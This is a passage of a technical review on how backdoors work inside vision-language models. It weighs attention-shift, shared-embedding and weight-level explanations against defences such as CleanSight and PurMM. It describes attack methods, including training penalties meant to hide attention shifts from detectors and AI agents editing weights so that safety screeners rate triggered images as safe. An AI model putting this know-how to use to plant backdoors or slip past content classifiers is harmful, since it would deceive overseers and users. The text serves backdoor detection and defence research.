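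Both statements could describe a single sequence, in which the text positions take in information from the trigger's tokens in the middle layers and the model turns it into words in the late layers. The maps from Jiang and colleagues fit this sequence if attention to the trigger begins after layer 8 and continues while the model chooses its first word. CleanSight's interventions begin after layer 12 and still stop the target text, so the information that the text positions have taken in by then isn't enough to produce it.

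The sequence is plausible, but there is little evidence for its second half. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many images the logit-lens curves are based on, and they tracked only two words in answers to yes-or-no questions. If "you" rose before "You", as lower-case forms of answers did in a clean LLaVA model, the choice would come before layer 24.

On triggered images, the model apparently still favours "Yes" in middle layers where its attention is already abnormal. So the abnormal attention doesn't immediately prevent the model from reaching a suitable answer. Something in later layers seems to override that answer, and a lack of attention to the prompt can't be the whole reason.

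Activation patching could show at which layer the cue reaches the latest position. A researcher could copy that position's vector from a triggered run into a clean run, first at layer 12, then at 16, 20 and 24. If the target text appeared only from layer 20 onwards, the model would have needed the middle layers to collect the cue. If the target text appeared only once "You" was already readable through the lens, the high attention in the middle layers would probably matter less than this view implies, at least at that position.

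### Whether the shift is necessary or sufficient

If the backdoor depends on abnormal attention, an attacker shouldn't be able to train a working backdoor that leaves attention normal. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding penalties to the training of three attacks. One penalty applied to a high visual-to-prompt ratio, another to the whitened distance, and a third to uneven attention within the picture. CleanSight still flagged 92% to 100% of the triggered images.

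The penalty on the whitened distance reduced the ASR of the invisible trigger to 52.7% and that of the corner patch to 88.4%, but the blended cartoon still succeeded 98.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a backdoor inherently redirects attention and can't fully hide the shift. Their results support this for the penalties they tried. But a penalty competes with the other goals of training, and a stronger one, or one that acted on other layers, might have worked better. To judge how closely the backdoor and the shift are tied, we would need to know how far each penalty lowered the ratios.

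The same experiments suggest that abnormal attention isn't enough to produce the target text. When 10% of the training examples were poisoned, the invisible trigger produced the target text in only 37.1% of cases, yet CleanSight's detection rate was 100%. When 1% were poisoned, the figures were 57.0% and 97%. If the detection rates cover all triggered images, as they normally would, then with 10% poisoning about 63% of the images had abnormal attention without producing the target text. In those images, the shift in attention may have been strong enough to exceed the detection threshold but too weak to change the answer. Plotting the ratio against the probability of "You" for each image would help to settle this.

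### How attention relates to the target text

Even a complete shift of attention to the trigger couldn't specify the target text, because an attention weight determines only how much information a head takes from a token, not what that information is. If a head gave 76% of its visual attention to an ordinary patch of sky, the model would receive a lot of information about sky. For a trigger to produce "You have been hacked lol.", its tokens must also carry information that makes those words likely. Jiang and colleagues saw attention move to the trigger when the target text was a refusal, so a similar shift can precede quite different words.

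In the main CleanSight experiments, only the adaptor changed, so it must have learned to turn the trigger into vectors that the existing attention heads score highly and that push the model towards the target text. The attention view then describes how the language model uses the visual tokens, but it is incomplete without the second view's account of what those tokens contain.

In PurMM, Jiang and colleagues implanted their backdoors with LoRA modules, which can change how the language model itself computes attention. Some of the attention capture they observed may therefore come from altered attention heads, whereas in the main CleanSight models it has to begin with altered tokens.

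Insertion backdoors are a harder case for the attention view, because the model has to describe the scene, write the target text and then go back to describing the scene. Zhang and colleagues found TrojVLM harder to defend against than the other attacks. They conjecture that its training objective, which keeps the rest of the answer accurate, shifts attention only mildly, but they don't measure this separately.

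The timing of the measurement could also matter. With an insertion backdoor, the first word of the answer is often ordinary, and attention to the trigger may rise only when the target text is about to begin. But CleanSight worked better against VLOOD, another insertion attack, on the question-answering tasks, so timing is unlikely to be the only reason. Measuring the ratio at every word would test the attention view more directly. If the view is right, the ratio should rise just before the target text begins and fall once the model returns to the caption.

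## The view that the link sits in the language model's own representations

The fourth view is that the language model contains a rule linking a particular internal state to the target text. This rule would explain why the model writes one phrase and not another, which high attention to the trigger's tokens doesn't explain. An image would then be one of several ways to reach that state, and a word in the prompt might be another.

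In a strong version of this view, the attack wrote the rule into the language model's weights. This can be true only where the attack changed those weights, as in BackdoorVLM's default setting or PurMM's LoRA modules. In a weaker version, the rule was there before the attack. This must be so in TrojVLM, if the rule is in the language model at all, because that model was frozen. But then the attack changed only the adaptor, and the fourth view just describes how an ordinary language model responds to the changed adaptor.

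### Words and visual tokens in one vector space

In LLaVA and similar models, the language model processes visual tokens $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and word embeddings $w_1, \dots, w_m$ in the same way, with no label to mark which vectors come from the image. Suppose someone has trained the model to respond to a trigger word with the embedding $e$. If a visual token equaled $e$, the first layer would process it much as it processes the word, apart from the effect of its position.

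Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, turn this into a hypothesis. They propose that the backdoor activates whenever

$$e \in \{v_1, \dots, v_n, w_1, \dots, w_m\}$$

wherever in the sequence $e$ appears. They also offer a proof that a visual version of the trigger must then exist, but it assumes that the encoder and adaptor are invertible, so that some picture produces the required vector. Real encoders may have no such picture for an arbitrary word. A shared space makes this route possible but doesn't guarantee that an image can take it.

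### A text backdoor activated through the picture

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on thirteen VLMs from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each one on text alone, using 200 prompts and copies of them with a trigger added. No image passed through the model, so the encoder and adaptor did not change. They paired each of four text triggers with each of four target behaviours, including a fixed refusal and an insult, to make 16 backdoored versions of each model. Without an image, the text triggers produced the refusal at least 96.5% of the time.

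Most of the experiments change the visual tokens directly instead of the pixels. The team paired 100 COCO photographs with the request "Describe the image." and overwrote 10% of the visual tokens with the trigger's word embeddings. The table shows how often some of the models refused when the trigger was an invented word. Llama 3.2, in the last row, is a fourteenth model with a different design.

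| Model | Trigger word in the text | Trigger vectors among the visual tokens | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral), 7B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna), 7B | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna), 13B | 100% | 99.5% | 71.5% |
| InternVL-3, 14B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL, 2B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 12B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

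Results from Qwen2-VL, Gemma-3 and the Mistral version of LLaVA clearly support the hypothesis. In both sizes of Gemma-3, a single insertion among the visual tokens produced a refusal for at least 99% of the photographs, and neither model refused any of them without the insertion.

The other columns can only be interpreted alongside the last one. InternVL-3 14B refused to describe any photograph, with or without a trigger, although it had refused only 2% of clean prompts without a picture. Fine-tuning on a few hundred text prompts had apparently made it likely to refuse any unfamiliar input. The photograph tests covered two of the target behaviours and produced complete figures for 102 combinations of model, target and trigger. In 28 of these, the model showed the target behaviour on more than half of the photographs without a trigger. The inserted vectors raised the rate by at least 50 percentage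 points in 32 of the 102.

Wang and colleagues also report that moving a trigger from text to image can raise the attack success rate by up to 330%. This figure seems to be a relative increase from a low baseline in one version of Gemma-3 4B, where the word in the text produced the insult 18.5% of the time and the inserted vectors produced it 80% of the time.

Some of the results contradict the hypothesis as stated. If the presence of $e$ were enough, adding copies to an input that already contained the trigger would not weaken the trigger's effect. But in the Mistral version of LLaVA, a two-word trigger at the start of the prompt produced a refusal every time by itself, and only 3% of the time when the team also put the trigger's vectors among the visual tokens. These vectors had no effect on that model when they appeared only among the visual tokens. Position or context must matter for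 some triggers, perhaps because fine-tuning always presented this one at the start of a prompt.

The comparisons also lack an unattacked model as a control, so they don't show how such a model responds when a tenth of its visual tokens become copies of a nonsense word. An unattacked model would be unlikely to reply with the insult, but it might refuse.

### From inserted vectors to actual pictures

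An attacker who controls only the image can't write vectors into the model, so Wang and colleagues also looked for altered photographs whose features approximate the trigger word's embedding. They tried this with 100 photographs on each of eight of the backdoored models. They succeeded with all 100 in LLaVA-1.6 13B, 83 in InternVL-3 2B and 48 in InternVL-3 1B. In two others only four photographs worked, and in the remaining three none did within the limit they had set.

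In the Mistral version of LLaVA and in Gemma-3 4B, inserted vectors had produced the insult for every photograph, but the search found no picture that did the same. The language model could evidently respond to the right vector, and the difficulty lay in getting the encoder and adaptor to output it. A shared space is therefore only part of the explanation, because pictures must also be able to reach the relevant region of that space.

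The successes don't prove that the picture worked through the trigger's embedding either. For comparison, the team ran a search that aimed only at the target output and ignored the embedding. It also succeeded with all 100 photographs in LLaVA-1.6 13B, and with 71 in InternVL-3 1B, more than the embedding-based method. Small changes to an image can make a model produce a chosen output even without a backdoor. Testing the same pictures on the model before fine-tuning would help show whether the backdoor was involved.

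Llama 3.2 provides a partial test of the shared space. Its image features never join the sequence of word embeddings, and the text positions access them through separate cross-attention layers. Overwriting up to 90% of the image features with the trigger's vectors never produced the target behaviour, though the trigger word in the text still worked every time for two of the four refusal triggers. The explanation predicts this result, but Llama 3.2 is only one model, and it also differs from the others in other ways.

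The experiments show that the link need not be visual. A language model can learn it from text alone, and in some VLMs a signal arriving through an unmodified encoder can then activate it. But the experiments don't show that backdoors trained on images work this way. Training that pairs a black square with a sentence doesn't require the model to learn a rule that a word could also activate. The reverse experiment would be more relevant to those backdoors. A researcher could record the visual tokens that activate an image-trained backdoor, then look for ordinary words that bring the language model to the same state. If some prompt without a picture produced the target text, there would be a much stronger case that the model had learned a rule that either images or text can activate.

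### A backdoor written directly into the weights

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 models insert image-triggered backdoors into VLMs by editing the weights, without any training. This is a different kind of evidence because someone designed the mechanisms, so we know much better than usual which parts do what.

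Three of the five target models screen images for unsafe content, and the backdoor makes them rate a triggered image as safe. The other two read text in documents, and the backdoor makes them answer "1337" to any question. The attack success rate was between 93% and 100% for the first group and between 78% and 100% for the second. Performance on clean images barely changed, and the edits modified at most about 0.023% of a model's weights.

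In the models that write text, units at the front of the image encoder detect the cue. Channels that ordinary images hardly use then carry the signal through the encoder and the adaptor. In the language model, an attention head collects the signal, and MLP neurons make the target tokens more likely, one after another. So a small set of dedicated components is enough to link an image trigger to exact wording. The encoder doesn't have to represent the triggered image as a picture of anything, and the first three views can each be right about part of this path.

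Qwen2-VL's failures suggest that detecting the cue and writing the text are separate steps. The model answered "1337" on only 78% of triggered receipts, and the failures were concentrated on tall, narrow ones. Each failure was a garbled version of the target, never the correct answer, so the trigger had still taken effect and only the wording was wrong. When Dabholkar and colleagues stored this model's weights at 4-bit precision, the exact target disappeared, but the trigger still corrupted every answer. Counting only exact matches would have given an ASR of zero, even though most of the mechanism was intact.

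On ShieldGemma 2, one of the screening models, the two agents put the link in different places. The Opus agent edited the final layer of the language model so that the trigger shifts the decision towards "safe". The Mythos agent edited the image encoder so that a triggered image yields the visual tokens of a blank grey picture, which the unedited language model then correctly rates as harmless. On UnsafeBench, a set of safe and unsafe images, the attack success rates were 100% and 99%, so the success rate does not show where the link is. The account of the second method rests on the agent's own log, and ShieldGemma only chooses between two verdicts, a much simpler task than writing a sentence. Still, this is the clearest demonstration that the first and fourth views can both be true of one architecture.

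These models would also be a good test of the third view. Zhang and colleagues concluded in the CleanSight paper that a backdoor inherently redirects attention, but a design that needs only one attention head to pick up the cue might work with a much smaller shift in attention than they saw.

### Built mechanisms and learned ones

A mechanism built by an agent is evidence of what a network can do, but much weaker evidence of what training makes it do. *TrojanMaxxing* instructed its agents to propose how the model detects the trigger, how the signal reaches the output and how the target output is produced, so it's unsurprising that the results have stages corresponding to those questions. The agents also had to protect the model's normal behaviour, so they favoured neurons that are almost inactive on clean images. Fine-tuning follows no such plan and changes whichever weights reduce the error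 on the training examples, including weights that serve other functions.

The best evidence about learned mechanisms comes from text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during the original training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. Using activation patching, the researchers ranked the attention heads that matter most for the trigger and those that matter most when a model continues a text that is already in French or German. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index,

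$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which came to between 0.18 and 0.43 for the ten highest-ranked heads in each set. That means that three to six of the ten were the same, where chance would give almost none. The trigger thus seems to work partly through heads that the model already uses to keep to a language, which is close to the opposite of the agents' preference for idle neurons.

The overlap doesn't prove that those heads are necessary. Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict, but had no significant effect for French in the two larger models. A model also already has many mechanisms for writing French but none dedicated to "You have been hacked lol," so training a backdoor with an arbitrary target may have to create more new ones.

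Another result from Dabholkar and colleagues could help measure the gap. They gave an AI agent read-only access to a model's weights, without the original model or any images, and asked whether someone had edited them. The agent flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones, using signs that included abrupt irregularities in a few layers and output weights that lined up with target words such as "Safe". Running the same audit on VLMs with trained backdoors would show whether fine-tuning leaves similar traces. If it leaves none, the built circuits are probably a poor model of the learned ones.

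### Detecting, passing on and writing

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to investigate which of Gaperon's internal features detect the trigger and which cause the language switch. They call a feature a detector if it separates triggered prompts from controls, which included ordinary requests to translate into French or German. They call it a causal handle only if intervening on it changes the output. They test this by removing the feature while the model processes a triggered prompt (ablation) to see whether the switch stops, and by adding it on a clean prompt (steering) to see whether the switch begins.

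The two kinds of feature often differed. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the team found near-perfect detectors in the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. But steering with features from the attention or MLP outputs produced French in at most 2% of cases, compared with 89% for the residual stream. In the strongest French run, ablating the selected residual features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. These are the best results from a sweep over many autoencoders, so they show that features with these effects exist, but not that a typical autoencoder finds them.

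In the last layer, 31, the best French feature mostly promoted common French function words. Steering it and the other candidates produced French in at most 3% of cases, and ablating them left the switch intact (71% before, 77% after). Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as a record of a choice the model has already made.

The results for the German trigger were less clear. Ablation could cut the rate of switching to German from 92% to 0%, yet in the layer-by-layer runs steering never produced German more than 1% of the time. The team suggests that the training data contained too little German for one feature to start the switch. Their own results make this doubtful, because when they trained autoencoders on data with the triggers removed, one feature steered clean prompts into German 93% of the time. Those autoencoders could represent "continue in German" but lost the trigger's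 signal, since passing a triggered prompt through them was enough to stop the switch. The trigger's signal therefore seems to be distinct from the general instruction to write German, even if both have the same result.

This division of labour fits an earlier study that the team cites. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French trigger through the same model in three stages. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last position, none contributing more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers. Finally, the MLP in the last layer turns it into a preference for French words, which accounts for about 62% of the effect.

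In the middle stage, probes trained to tell French from English classify the triggered text as English, most clearly in layers 17 to 26. Yet corrupting the last position in any of those layers stops the switch. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's normal representation of French, meaning that it points in an unrelated direction. But they concede that the normal direction is poorly defined in those layers, so it is safer to conclude that the probes miss a signal that the model later uses. The logit lens could also miss such a signal, so the late rise of "You" in Zhang and colleagues' backdoored LLaVA doesn't rule out an earlier one.

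The three Gaperon studies share most of their authors as well as their models, so they are not independent confirmations of one another.

### The same stages with an image trigger

Research on image triggers has covered parts of such a sequence. Lyu and colleagues studied how the adaptor picks up the trigger, and Zhang and colleagues studied attention in the middle layers and word choice in the late ones. Neither study ablated or steered individual features to find out which detect the trigger and which control the text. The VLM in *TrojanMaxxing* has an image trigger and all the stages of the sequence, but only because the agents put those stages there.

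The results for text triggers can't be assumed to hold for image triggers. The Latin phrase comes at the end of the prompt, so the model predicts the next word from the position of the phrase's last token, which makes a bottleneck there almost unavoidable. An image trigger's signal may reach that position by many routes. The first stage may also finish before the language model begins, if the adaptor already gives the trigger a distinctive vector.

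Sparse autoencoders could help distinguish the two versions of the fourth view. If the attacker froze the language model, the features that carry the trigger's signal must already exist in the unattacked model, and steering them there should also produce the target text. If the attacker trained the language model, steering some of the features might produce the target text only in the backdoored copy, which would mean that the language model had learned part of the link itself.

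## What happens when tokens or attention are removed

Several teams have removed visual tokens from backdoored VLMs with learned image triggers, or changed how much attention the tokens receive, and checked whether the target text still appeared. These interventions are less precise than steering individual features. The results bear on two disputes. One is whether the shift of attention towards the trigger causes the target text or only accompanies it. The other is whether the trigger's signal stays in the tokens that cover it.

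### Distorting the picture or flattening attention

In the CleanSight paper, Zhang and colleagues disturbed a backdoored LLaVA model in two ways. The first was to distort the pixels by mirroring the picture, shrinking it and rotating it. The second left the pixels alone and evened out the attention that the output positions give to the visual tokens. If a head gives visual token $j$ the weight $\alpha_j$, and all $n$ visual tokens together receive $A$, flattening with strength $\lambda$ would replace the weight with

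$$\alpha'_j = (1-\lambda)\,\alpha_j + \lambda\,\frac{A}{n}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\lambda = 1$ every patch receives the same weight. Zhang and colleagues describe the method only as interpolation with a uniform distribution, so this report assumes that the picture's total share $A$ stays the same.

Distorting the pixels reduced the attack success rate (ASR) only slightly. Flattening reduced it quickly, and at full strength the target text disappeared, although the trigger's pixels were intact. In a backdoored CLIP model, distorting the pixels reduced the ASR much more. Zhang and colleagues base their claim that low-level visual patterns don't matter on this comparison.

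The contrast with CLIP is hard to interpret because the two models differ in several ways. CLIP doesn't write text, and the CLIP model was trained from scratch on poisoned data. In LLaVA, the attack changed only the adaptor, using 3,000 examples, half of which contained the trigger.

Other results in the same paper suggest the claim about pixels is too strong. On COCO captions, the same kind of distortion cut the corner patch's attack success rate (ASR) from 99% to 31%, with little harm to captions of clean images. A defence called ZIP degrades an image and then has an image generator restore it. On four datasets, it cut the ASR of a trigger that slightly warps the whole image to between 2% and 7%.

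Gaussian blur failed almost completely on the question-answering datasets, where the ASR stayed above 98% for all six attacks. But the software mixed the blurred picture with the original, which kept 30% of its strength, so a sharp copy of the trigger remained at reduced contrast. A faint copy may well be enough to activate the backdoor, since one of the six attacks uses a cartoon blended into the photograph at only 20% strength.

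Distorting an image can also activate the backdoor without a trigger. In the model with the invisible trigger, spatial distortion reduced the score on clean VQAv2 questions from 65.49 to 9.38. Zhang and colleagues investigated drops like this and found that the model often wrote the target text for clean images too. An attack success rate of 100% on distorted triggered images therefore doesn't show that the trigger survived the distortion, because the model might have written the target text for any image distorted in that way.

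Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026) report a counterexample in *FreqDoor*. Their trigger is a faint change in an image's frequencies, spread over the whole picture, and they too trained only the adaptor. Blurring the image cut the ASR in a LLaVA model from 98.4% to 8.5% on Flickr8k captions. On the same dataset, the ASR after blurring was still 61.5% in BLIP-2 and 75.9% in InstructBLIP. How well a backdoor withstands changes to the pixels evidently depends on the trigger, the distortion and the model.

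The flattening result is more interesting, but flattening may also destroy the model's ordinary ability to read images. When all patches have equal weight, each head receives only their average, so it can't pick out a dog or a road sign any more than it can the trigger. The comparison reports only the ASR, which counts a garbled answer as a success for the defence. When Kang and colleagues redistributed attention in every head, LLaVA-1.5 could no longer respond. To rule out similar damage here, we'd need to know how well the flattened model answers questions about clean images.

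Under the formula above, flattening returns no attention to the prompt in the layer where it acts, yet the target text disappeared. If the model could still read the picture, then the prompt's loss of attention can't be enough to produce the target text, and the concentration of attention on a few visual tokens is a more likely cause.

### Pruning the tokens that attract attention

CleanSight's own intervention is more selective. After it flags an image, it examines the attention that the latest position $q$ gives to each visual token in layer 12, and it collects the tokens

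$$\Omega = \left\{\, j : \max_h \alpha_{q,j}^{12,h} > \tau \,\right\}$$

where $h$ runs over the layer's heads and $\tau$ is a threshold, 0.0001 by default. A token enters $\Omega$ if even one head gives it more than that. In every later layer, CleanSight then lowers the attention scores of these tokens so far that no position can draw on them, and it keeps them blocked while the model writes its answer.

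Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight on LLaVA-1.5 with six attacks and four datasets. Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 92% and 100%. With CleanSight, it was never above 4.74%, and it was exactly zero in 15 of the 24 combinations. CleanSight also reduced the ASR to zero in InstructBLIP, Qwen2-VL and the larger LLaVA-1.5. In a LLaVA model whose backdoor was in LoRA modules, it reduced the ASR to at most 5.08%.

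In the supplement, Zhang and colleagues also put backdoors into four sizes of the newer Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, using a patch, a blended cartoon or an invisible pattern as the trigger. All twelve backdoors had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, and CleanSight reduced it to zero in every case. Scores on clean questions fell by at most 2.6 points. So the result isn't limited to LLaVA's design or to small models.

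Zhang and colleagues varied the pruning threshold on VQAv2, assuming that every triggered image had been correctly identified. At a threshold of about 0.001, the target text had almost disappeared and the model answered questions about triggered images nearly as well as questions about clean ones, so pruning had not simply stopped the model from working. They don't report this check for flattening.

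### Zeroing tokens before the language model reads them

Jiang and colleagues intervened earlier in the network with PurMM, which runs the model once to find visual tokens with unusually high attention, sets those tokens to zero at the language model's input, and runs the model again. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5, measured by accuracy for the two question-answering datasets, ScienceQA and IconQA, and by CIDEr for the Flickr30k captions. The last column gives the undefended model's score on clean images.

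| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Score on triggered images before | Score on triggered images after | Score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 99.55% | 0.84% | 0.35 | 83.94 | 87.26 |
| IconQA | 84.40% | 4.04% | 11.11 | 72.56 | 82.30 |
| Flickr30k | 83.00% | 5.40% | 11.23 | 65.37 | 71.23 |

The caption results are the most informative because a model can answer some multiple-choice science questions from the text alone, but it can't write an accurate caption without the image. PurMM restored the caption score to about 92% of its clean value, so the zeroed tokens can't have contained most of what the model needed from the image. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many tokens they zeroed, but the removal was apparently quite selective in this case.

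It worked less well on InternVL2.5, another open VLM, where the ASR started between 85% and 97% and fell to 8.5% on ScienceQA, 27.3% on Flickr30k and 31.5% on IconQA. Either attention didn't identify all the tokens that carried the signal, or the remaining tokens also carried enough of it. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Extra copies of the trigger made little difference to PurMM's effectiveness in LLaVA. Jiang and colleagues tried two symmetrically placed squares and three randomly placed ones, expecting the multiple squares to disperse the attention. On ScienceQA, PurMM still reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 2.93% and 3.57%, respectively.

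### Is the extra attention the cause?

Blocking a route shows that the model needs it, but not that high attention causes the model to write the target text. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the tokens covering an ordinary object, LLaVA-1.5 often failed to name it. Those tokens carried information that the model needed, and the result doesn't show that they drew attention away from other tokens. A trigger whose tokens received ordinary attention would also stop working if someone removed them.

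The trigger tokens' contribution to a head's output depends on both their attention weight and their content. CleanSight sets the weight almost to zero, which also keeps their content from reaching the head's output. PurMM erases the content at the input, which also removes whatever made the tokens attract attention. Because each method removes both the weight and the content, we can't tell from a lower ASR which one mattered.

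A better test would keep the content of the trigger's tokens and remove only the excess attention to them. A researcher could record the attention weights at the same positions in a clean copy of the image, then hold the trigger's tokens to those weights in the triggered run. If the target text still appeared, the extra attention would not be necessary to produce it. The reverse test would raise attention to those positions in the clean image. This would probably not produce the target text, because the model would only receive more information about a corner of the sky.

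Flattening is the closest published experiment to the first test. If a trigger covers nine of the 576 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5, full flattening still gives those nine tokens 1.6% of the attention on the image. The model can therefore still draw on the trigger about as much as on any other patch, yet it stops writing the target text. This is some evidence that the backdoor needs more than ordinary attention on the trigger, provided the flattened model could still use visual information at all.

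Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained to keep their attention normal were still detected by CleanSight.

The attention shift is probably part of the causal path in these models, because it lets enough of the trigger's content through. The CleanSight paper makes the stronger claim that attention stealing is the causal factor that activates the backdoor.

### What random removal implies about location

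Zhang and colleagues also replaced the selective step with random removal of 90% of the visual tokens from each flagged image. The ASR remained 100% for the corner patch and the blended cartoon, and 98.83% for the invisible pattern. They present this as evidence that a defence has to choose carefully which tokens to remove. The corner-patch result is also hard to reconcile with the view that the signal stays in the trigger's own tokens.

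A short calculation shows why. (Neither this one nor the others below come from the CleanSight paper.) The patch is 30 pixels wide and sits in the upper left corner. In a 336-pixel input divided into 14-pixel patches, it touches nine tokens, in three rows of three. If each token has a 90% chance of removal, the chance that all nine disappear is

$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

If only those nine tokens carried the signal, the model would have no trace of the trigger in about 39% of images, and the ASR could be at most about 61%. This assumes one surviving token is always enough, and if the backdoor needed two, the limit would be about 23%. Five of the nine tokens contain only a two-pixel-wide strip of the trigger. If only the four fully covered tokens carried the signal, the limit would be 34%.

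The observed 100% isn't a lucky sample either. Most of the percentages in the paper are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test of about 256 images, and a limit of 61% would allow roughly 157 successes. We can turn the calculation around and ask how many tokens would have to carry a usable signal. If any one of $K$ tokens is enough, the highest possible ASR is $1 - 0.9^K$:

| Tokens carrying the signal | Chance that none survives | Highest possible ASR |
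|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 9 | 39% | 61% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |
| 42 | 1.2% | 98.8% |

Getting 256 successes out of 256 is reasonably likely only if the failure rate is below about 1%. A rate that low would require more than 40 tokens, several times as many as the patch touches.

These numbers depend on how the random removal worked, which Zhang and colleagues describe only briefly. The calculation assumes a new random choice for each image. If they had used one choice for all images, the corner patch would have been either kept in every image or removed from every image, and an ASR of 100% would not be surprising. The calculation also assumes that a removed token stays removed in every later layer.

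Alternatively, losing 90% of the tokens may activate the backdoor by itself, as some pixel distortions do. The experiment can't exclude this because CleanSight prunes only flagged images, so nearly all clean images kept their tokens. Removing a random 90% of the tokens from clean images would be an easy control.

Randomly removing tokens also affects the ones that remain. In *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that attention to a trigger depends on how many other visual tokens compete with it.

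As a control, Jiang and colleagues also zeroed a random 20% of the tokens, and LLaVA's ASR on ScienceQA fell only from 99.55% to 99.21%. This result reveals little about where the trigger's signal is located, because even a signal confined to the trigger's tokens would almost always survive. Their black square would be 21 pixels wide in a 336-pixel input, and at the centre it touches about four tokens. The chance of zeroing all four is $0.2^4$, or 0.16%.

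### Where the signal could have spread

The signal in the CleanSight models could have spread to other tokens either in the image encoder or in the first 12 layers of the language model. It could also have reached the text positions before random removal began, but that isn't enough to produce the target text, because selective pruning from the same layer succeeds in preventing it. After random removal, the missing information must therefore come from the surviving visual tokens. In images where all nine trigger tokens were removed, those tokens must be from elsewhere in the picture.

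The encoder is an obvious candidate for spreading the trigger across tokens, because it mixes patches before the adaptor receives them. It was frozen, so the attack can't have taught it to do this, but an ordinary encoder may leave faint traces of a conspicuous patch in many tokens. LLaVA's adaptor applies the same small network to every token, so during training it could learn to amplify such a trace wherever it occurs, even in tokens far from the patch. Information about ordinary objects mostly stays in the tokens that cover them, but training doesn't normally reward a model for amplifying weak traces of an object elsewhere.

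The trigger's signal could also spread in the language model's early layers. Because the patch is in the upper left corner, nearly all the other visual tokens can attend to it, and the model has twelve layers to copy the signal to them before any pruning.

The PurMM results favour the second route. Jiang and colleagues zeroed tokens at the language model's input, before the model could copy information from them. If the encoder had left a usable signal in tokens across the image, the remaining tokens should still have produced the target text. In LLaVA they rarely did, although they carried enough information for good captions. If the signal spreads within the language model, that would explain why removing tokens works at the input but removing random tokens fails after layer 12.

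The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different backdoors. Jiang and colleagues trained LoRA modules and put the trigger at the centre, while Zhang and colleagues trained the adaptor. PurMM also chooses tokens by attention, so it might have zeroed distant tokens that had picked up the signal in the encoder. We can't tell whether it did without knowing how many tokens were zeroed and where they were.

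If the backdoor responds to the patch wherever it appears, as TrojVLM does, moving the patch to the lower right corner could separate the two routes without any new training. Few or no visual tokens would then come after the patch in the sequence, so the language model could hardly copy the signal to other visual tokens, but the encoder could still spread it. If the ASR after random removal fell towards 61%, the early layers of the language model would be responsible for the spread, and if it stayed near 100%, the encoder would have to be.

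The finding is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' report that about 1% of the image tokens were enough to produce the target text. They kept the trigger's tokens and removed the rest, whereas Zhang and colleagues often removed the trigger's tokens and left some others. A signal that starts in a few tokens and spreads would produce both results, although TrojVLM's Q-Former and LLaVA's adaptor are too different for a direct comparison.

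### How selective is selective pruning?

Selective pruning seems to reduce ASR to near zero by removing the trigger's own tokens, because the tokens with the highest attention in the published patch example are those over the trigger. But the default threshold is so low that CleanSight may remove much more than the trigger.

Suppose a head in layer 12 gives 30% of its attention to the picture. Shared among 576 visual tokens, the average weight is

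$$\frac{0.30}{576} \approx 0.0005$$

which is about five times the threshold of 0.0001. An ordinary token would therefore exceed it. Even a head that gave the picture only 5.8% of its attention would bring every token to the threshold if it spread that attention evenly ($576 \times 0.0001 = 0.0576$).

CleanSight takes the maximum attention each token receives across 32 heads and prunes the token if that maximum exceeds one ten-thousandth of a head's attention. A head that concentrates on a few patches gives many others almost nothing, but a token is kept only if all 32 heads give it that little. CleanSight quite possibly removes most of the picture from the later layers.

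When Zhang and colleagues applied CleanSight's pruning to every image, including the clean ones, scores on clean VQAv2 questions fell by 9 to 14 points. The score of the model with the corner-patch backdoor fell from 62.63 to 52.47. Clean images have no trigger, so CleanSight was removing tokens that the model still needed. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tokens were pruned, and the loss would probably be this moderate even if nearly all of them were. Knock-out experiments on clean LLaVA models suggest that much of the visual information the model uses has already reached the question by layer 12. Zhang and colleagues offer the same explanation for why pruning does so little damage.

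InstructBLIP's language model receives only 32 visual tokens from the Q-Former, so a head that gives the picture 30% of its attention gives each token an average of 0.009, over 90 times the default threshold. If Zhang and colleagues used the same threshold there, they probably cut off nearly all 32 tokens. The ASR of zero would then show that the backdoor needs some visual input after the pruning starts, but not which token carries the trigger.

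The higher threshold of about 0.001 gives better evidence for selectivity, because it is above the average weight in the first example and using it still removed nearly all the target text. But different heads attend to different patches, so the combined set could still be large. A single head with 30% of its attention on the picture could give almost 300 tokens weights above 0.001.

The pruning results could therefore also mean that the backdoor depends on information from many visual tokens and needs it later in the network than an ordinary answer does. Selective pruning would then stop the target text because it removes nearly every token that the later layers use. Random pruning would fail to stop it because the 58 remaining tokens include several that carry the signal. This interpretation would also fit the logit-lens curves, in which the target's first word overtakes the correct answer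 only in the last quarter of the network.

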